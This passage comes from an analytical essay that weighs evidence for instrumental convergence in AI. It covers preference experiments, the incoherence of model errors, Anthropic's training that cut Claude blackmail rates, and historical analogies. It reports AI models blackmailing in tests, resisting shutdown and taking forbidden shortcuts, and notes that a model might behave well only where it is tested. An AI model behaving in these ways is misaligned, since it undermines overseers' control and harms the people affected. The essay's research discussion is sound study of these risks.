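A model's preferences are much less worrying if it does nothing to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first replicated the main result of *Utility Engineering* with seven newer models, predicting 94 percent of held-out choices. They then entered the models in writing and translation competitions. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer compared the entries.

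If the models cared about these outcomes, they should have worked harder for the ones they liked. Judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, though. Judges preferred their work 76.8 percent of the time when the prompt directly appealed for effort, and 61.2 percent of the time when it called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled".

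However, when the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so an outcome can affect effort if training has given the model a strong enough reaction to it. But the finely graded rankings in *Utility Engineering* seem to have little influence on effort. The kind of role a model plays matters more, which again fits a theory of imitation.

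Asking a model to choose between pairs of options mainly tests whether it ranks the options consistently, but a utility function must also capture how strongly it prefers one option to another. If a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) checked relationships like this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and found that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' answers. The models were judging what someone else would pay, so the result is evidence about how well they reason with utilities, not about their own preferences.

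### Whether mistakes become less consistent

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, had made nearly the opposite prediction to Yudkowsky's. In 2023 he suggested that more intelligent things tend to be more of a "hot mess", whose behaviour is harder to explain by any single goal. He and his colleagues have since tested this on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts:

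error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 8 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should make errors that come from bias. The researchers called the share of error due to variance "incoherence", and estimated it by asking a model the same question at least 30 times.

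On science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because models reason longer about harder questions, but the pattern remained when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made errors that were less incoherent on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones.

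Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it rises whenever bias falls faster than variance, even if both are falling. On the hardest questions, larger models had less of both, so these results do not show that larger models become more erratic overall. Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several answers reduced variance, and that a larger allowance for reasoning usually reduced incoherence slightly. Models have since completed much longer tasks, which they could hardly do without correcting many of their own mistakes.

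The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that training had not meaningfully rewarded wrong ones. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors will dominate as models improve. Alignment theorists have this case in mind, so the study does not refute them. But it is evidence against the assumption that capability alone makes a system pursue one goal steadily through a long task.

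These findings don't contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues. A model can give consistent answers to hundreds of short questions about its preferences and still behave differently each time it attempts a long task. Omohundro's argument requires consistent behavior on long tasks, for which there is less evidence.

### How far training reaches

If convergence were strong, developers would find it hard to train away, because a capable model could keep rediscovering that survival and resources help with its goals. Newer Claude models should then be at least as likely to use blackmail as older ones. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of its own research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero on the original test.

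How Anthropic achieved this matters, because a model can learn to pass a test without changing much otherwise. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down temptations very similar to those in the tests, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

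They got an equally large improvement from conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. This set was 28 times smaller than the largest collection of test-like examples, and a model trained on it also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

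Training directly on test-like scenarios did not bring the same general improvement. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on such scenarios, but Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A score of zero is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour for those two models than for later ones. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they have not thought of.

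Anthropic researchers found that the benefits of the constitution documents and stories survived later reinforcement learning. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers had less success with a similar approach. They trained a model on documents about badly behaved AIs, and its behaviour became worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs. The results may differ because Anthropic's later training was aimed at making models harmless. Either way, the stories a model is trained on do not fully determine its behaviour, which is a problem for the simplest version of the imitation theory.

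Anthropic's training also did not fully turn its models into the character the company describes. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model's answers about its beliefs differed depending on whether they asked what Claude thinks or what the model itself thinks, even with Opus 4.5. They say it is not yet clear whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore still reply to the falling blackmail rates that a model could behave well wherever its developers thought to test it and pursue something else in a situation they had not foreseen.

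## How much the record of past frameworks should count

Experiments have not settled how far the general claims about optimizers are true, so the record of past frameworks might help in judging them. On this argument, most sweeping theories about many unrelated fields claimed too much, so theories of powerful optimizers probably do too.

This kind of reasoning often works well. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes reference class forecasting, in which a planner finds similar past projects, looks at how they turned out, and places the new project within that range, without trying to predict what in particular might go wrong. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells of a school curriculum that his team expected to finish writing in 18 to 30 months but that took eight years. After the team made its estimate, one member recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had never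 finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

That forecast worked because curriculum teams are fairly common and much alike. Unifying frameworks are rarer and differ greatly, and people disagree about which ones belong on the list. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the general difficulty in 1949, writing that one can put the same event into many classes, "from which different probabilities will result" (quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, 2026).

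### Lists of failures and lists of successes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reviews a decades-long debate among philosophers about a broader version of this inference. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed a dozen once-successful theories that turned out to be false, such as the phlogiston theory in chemistry and the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy. He guessed that for every highly successful past theory that still seems to describe real things, one could find about six that do not. On a common reading of his argument, today's successful theories are probably false too.

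Laudan picked his examples by hand. Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, searched two scientific dictionaries and a companion to the history of science, found 1,046 entries, and chose 40 at random. Scientists still accept 32 of these, have abandoned three, and are debating the other five. But this sample is biased too, because a dictionary of chemistry mostly contains ideas that chemists still use. It also includes entries such as "enzyme" and "isotope", which are much narrower than cybernetics or a theory of agents. *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* points out that projecting from a sample of theories to others requires the sample to be random, and nobody seems to have drawn a random sample of unifying frameworks.

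It is also unclear what should count as a failure. Laudan's list includes the caloric theory, which treats heat as a fluid that can't be created or destroyed. Carnot used this theory to work out the limit on the efficiency of engines. The limit is correct even though the fluid doesn't exist, so whether his work counts as a failure depends on whether we judge it by the things he believed in or by the relations that later physicists kept. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) draws a similar distinction and concludes that a pessimistic and an optimistic reading of the history of physics could both be right.

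The record has misled scientists before. In 1901 the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann complained that opponents of atomic theory were citing how often physicists had replaced esteemed hypotheses with totally different ones. Within about ten years, work by Albert Einstein and Jean Perrin on Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, had persuaded one major sceptic after another that atoms are real. The sceptics had been right about how often hypotheses fail, but this was a poor guide to whether atoms exist.

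### What the successful frameworks had early on

A list made up of catastrophe theory, cybernetics and general systems theory leaves out some equally broad frameworks that succeeded. Natural selection applies to bacteria, orchids and people, thermodynamics applies to anything that exchanges heat, and the theory of computation covers every machine that follows a definite procedure.

Natural selection did not look secure at first. In 1889, thirty years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the French critic Ferdinand Brunetière wondered whether it might soon be as forgotten as Descartes's vortices. Many biologists accepted evolution but doubted that selection was its main cause, and Darwin had no correct theory of inheritance. But people could already check parts of his explanation separately. Pigeon breeders had shown how much selection can change an animal, and anyone could see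 that offspring vary and resemble their parents. Darwin also said his theory would be ruined if anyone found a feature of one species that existed only for the good of another. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly a foot long, and predicted that some moth must have a tongue long enough to reach it. Entomologists described such a moth in 1903.

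In thermodynamics, people could measure the main quantities from the start, and the theory led to a surprising prediction. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had concluded from principles like Carnot's that one could turn water at its freezing point into ice mechanically, with no net work. His brother James thought this impossible, because water expands as it freezes and could push a piston, producing work for nothing. In *Theoretical Considerations on the Effect of Pressure in Lowering the Freezing Point* (1849), he resolved the contradiction by concluding that water under pressure must freeze at a lower temperature. He calculated a drop of about 0.0135 degrees Fahrenheit for each extra atmosphere, before anyone had looked for the effect.

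William Thomson then tested the prediction with a very sensitive thermometer filled with ether. *The effect of pressure in lowering the freezing-point of water experimentally demonstrated* (1850) reports a measured drop of 0.106 degrees at 8.1 atmospheres, where the theory implied 0.109. At 16.8 atmospheres he measured 0.232, and the theory implied 0.227. His apparatus was so crude that he attributed the close agreement partly to chance.

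Computability was tested by means other than experiment. Chen (2026), in *Varieties of confluence arguments*, recounts how the logician Alonzo Church came to believe that his formal system, the lambda calculus, could express every function that people can calculate by a definite method. At first, Church had almost convinced himself that it could not even express subtracting one from a number. His student Stephen Kleene worked out how to do it in 1932.

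Kurt Gödel still found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church answered that if Gödel proposed any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, he would prove that the lambda calculus covered it. Gödel presented a definition in 1934, though he wasn't convinced that it was complete, and Church and Kleene proved that it picked out exactly the same functions. Turing's machines were also equivalent, and so was a similar design by Emil Post, who had predicted that it would be. By 1946 Gödel thought that Turing had given "an absolute definition", one that did not depend on the choice of formal system. Church's proposal would have failed if anyone had found a calculable function that the lambda calculus could not express.

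In all these cases, outsiders could check the framework early on, and it could have failed. Zeeman's war model had no comparable check.

The theory of agency has a little of this. Some AI models have resisted being switched off, as Omohundro predicted, but imitation could also explain this. Unlike the Thomsons, Omohundro had no figure to compare with the results. The theorems about world models come closer, because researchers can recover an agent's world model from its choices and check it against the real environment.

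Definitions of power have not converged the way definitions of computability did. Turner and Tarsney define power differently, and Thorstad notes that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three senses of human disempowerment, none of which matches Turner's definition of power. If someone proved that several independent definitions of agency or power applied to the same systems, that would be strong evidence for the concept, and researchers could obtain it without a superintelligence.

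It may be too early to expect such a result. Carnot's book was about 25 years old when James Thomson made his prediction, and Omohundro's paper is only 18 years old. But the logicians needed only a few years to prove that their definitions agreed. Carnot's readers could also already measure temperature and work, whereas nobody can yet measure how much of an optimizer a system is.

### The exchange under Altair's post

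Altair argued that research on agents can proceed without experiments for now, as Turing's did. This led to a long dispute in the comments on *Agent foundations*, where an anonymous critic argued that such comparisons suffer from a selection effect. Most pure mathematics never has practical use, the critic said, but people tell stories only about the parts that do. The critic thought people give too much weight to Einstein's confidence in general relativity for the same reason. The critic added that computation might be "sort of a one-off", because mathematicians formalized it neatly but have failed to do so with many other intuitive ideas.

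A commenter called aysja replied by listing important concepts that came from thinking rather than experiments, including Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, several of Galileo's ideas about motion, information theory, Turing machines, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal". The commenter added that most experiments also lead nowhere, but nobody concludes that scientists should stop doing them. A low success rate also doesn't measure how valuable the successes are.

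The critic is right about the selection effect, and aysja's list does not avoid it, because it contains only successes. To estimate how often this kind of thinking works, one would also have to count failures such as Descartes's vortices. The critic answered that the listed ideas lasted because scientists went on to test them, which is true of most of them. Some also depended on experiments from the beginning, as when Schrödinger drew on measurements of how often X-rays cause mutations. The critic also argued that scientists learn something is wrong when an experiment contradicts a theory, but that someone can go on proving correct theorems about an irrelevant model forever.

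The critic went too far, though, in saying that working without experiments has "failed universally", since Turing's 1936 paper is a clear counterexample. Different definitions have also converged on concepts other than computation. Chen mentions set theorists who take the many equivalent definitions of weakly compact cardinals, a kind of very large infinite number, as good evidence that the concept is natural. But that concept arose within mathematics, while agency is harder to pin down because it is an informal idea about things in the world.

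I think aysja's point about value is a good reason to fund research on agents. If only one such programme in fifty produced something as useful as the theory of computation, that would easily justify funding all fifty. But this is no reason to believe any particular programme's conclusions. Someone could sensibly support Altair's work and give very little weight to forecasts based on the theory so far.

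Another commenter, Mateusz Bagiński, thought that the theory of agents might turn out like the theory of computation or the study of complex systems, in which researchers can prove some neat results but must observe or simulate much of the rest. Bagiński's example was Kleiber's law, which describes how an animal's energy use rises with its size. Biologists found the pattern by measuring animals before Geoffrey West and colleagues explained it mathematically from the networks that carry resources around the body.

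Complexity science is hard to classify as a success or a failure. Horgan dismissed it as a fad, and *On Complexity Science* criticizes the field's main textbook for comparing the subject to a half-excavated mosaic without ever describing the picture. People in the field disagree on what "complexity" means. David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, defines the subject as matter that behaves as if it had purposes, which would make it nearly the same subject as Altair's. One commenter expected people who knew alignment researchers' theories of agents to find complexity science less deep but impressively applicable. If the field is unfinished, it cannot yet count as either a success or a failure, and the same may be true of the theory of agents.

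### How the comparison class changes the answer

The estimate depends heavily on these choices. For example, suppose that one framework in ten is sound, so the odds that a new one is sound are 1 to 9, and that the evidence for the theory of optimizers is five times as likely if the theory is sound as if it isn't. The odds then become 5 to 9, a probability of about 36 percent.

The table keeps the evidence the same and changes only the comparison class.

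| Comparison class | Share that is sound | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One sound framework in fifty | 2% | 9% |
| One sound framework in ten | 10% | 36% |
| Catastrophe theory, cybernetics, general systems theory, information theory, theories of universal power laws and the free-energy principle, counting only information theory as sound | 17% | 50% |
| The same six, plus natural selection, thermodynamics and computability | 44% | 80% |

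Adding three famous successes to the list raises the probability from 50 to 80 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. The last row is surely too generous, because those three were chosen only because they succeeded. But lists of failures are biased in the same way, since people remember catastrophe theory partly because it failed publicly.

The figure of five is no more certain than the choice of class. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance that some models would resist being switched off during a task if instrumental convergence is true, and a 60 percent chance from imitation alone. Seeing such resistance is then 1.5 times as likely if convergence is true, which raises a prior of 10 percent to only 14 percent. A result that was 20 times as likely would raise the same prior to 69 percent. One experiment that clearly separated convergence from imitation could matter more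 than most disagreements about history.

Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, use similar reasoning to explain why philosophers who argue about scientific theories in general keep talking past one another. They connect this to the distinction between wholesale arguments, which cover all successful theories at once, and retail arguments about particular ones. Even the theory of optimizers may be too broad to judge as a whole. The evidence that an agent with many long tasks needs a world model is much better than the evidence that capable agents maximize a utility function, and a single probability for the whole framework hides this difference.

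The record is still a good reason to start out sceptical of a broad theory that few people have tested. But a prior of 10 percent is a guess, and someone who starts at 30 percent has not made an obvious mistake.

### What overreach would imply for risk

Even if the theory of optimizers overreaches, advanced AI will not necessarily be safe. Stockfish is a powerful optimizer that doesn't try to avoid being switched off, but companies are also training agents to carry out long tasks in the world, and many of those might. Newton's law of gravity is also inexact in some cases, leaving about 43 arcseconds per century of the shift in Mercury's orbit unexplained, yet engineers can still use it to send probes to other planets. However, they know from long experience where it works, and nobody has comparable experience with instrumental convergence.

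Thorstad draws a related lesson from Gallow's work and his own. Arguments for dangerous power-seeking usually assume very little about AI systems, and he thinks they need to assume more, particularly about a system's design, its ability to learn values, and its training environment. This criticizes the general theory, but it is also good advice for anyone who thinks the danger is real, because an argument about agents that a company has trained to earn profits over many years could succeed even if the argument about all optimizers fails.

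The record of past frameworks can reduce an overall estimate of risk by a smaller proportion than it reduces confidence in the theory. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 30 percent if the theory is sound and still 5 percent if it isn't, because a system could do great harm by imitating people or following a badly chosen goal. If the theory has a 36 percent chance of being sound, the total risk is 0.36 × 30 + 0.64 × 5, or 14 percent. If that chance falls to 10 percent, the total risk falls to 7.5 percent. These figures are invented, and the risk would fall by a larger proportion for someone who thinks the other dangers are negligible. But even someone who rejected the theory would need a separate argument that those dangers are small.

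The theory's failure would also set back some plans to make AI safe. Researchers such as Kosoy hope that a theory of intelligence will show which safety guarantees are possible. If no such theory exists, developers will have to rely more on testing each system, and tests cannot cover every situation.

People can take precautions against a danger without having a universal law about it. Cities require fire exits even though most buildings never burn down. In the comments on *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, its writer says that regulation to prevent the development and release of superintelligence should be a much higher priority than any safety research, at least until there are strong guarantees that it is safe. This argument relies on our not knowing what such a system would do, so it doesn't need a theory that predicts the system's behavior.

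Thorstad replies that strong policies need correspondingly strong arguments. He points to the British government's 2023 international summit, a gift of more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute, and a California bill aimed largely at existential risks from AI, which the governor later vetoed. He thinks the two main arguments behind these efforts are the argument from power-seeking and the argument that AI will improve itself extremely quickly, which he has also criticized. Unjustified alarm also harms people, because money and attention spent on AI risk are not available for poverty or global health.

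Thorstad is right that the size of a possible disaster can't make up for every weakness in an argument, or people could justify almost any policy by imagining a large enough disaster. But a policy needs a stronger argument when it would sacrifice more. A modest chance that agents will resist shutdown is enough to justify requiring companies to test for it, because the tests are cheap. A worldwide ban on more capable systems would give up large benefits, perhaps including new medicines, so its supporters need much better evidence about those systems. Thorstad's objections therefore count heavily against a ban justified mainly by instrumental convergence, but much less against required testing.

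Optimistic theories need evidence as well. Boltzmann noted that if the frequent failure of old hypotheses is a reason to distrust atoms, it is also a reason to distrust his opponents' favourite equations. Similarly, people who distrust sweeping claims about dangerous AI should also distrust such claims about safe AI. Thorstad makes one himself when he says that as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments, their goals will go wrong in fewer ways, much as happens with humans. GPT-4o's answers to his questions are weak evidence for this, and capable models have differed widely in how often they take forbidden shortcuts. To test his claim properly, researchers would have to vary capability and the range of training environments separately, then put the models in situations unlike those in training.
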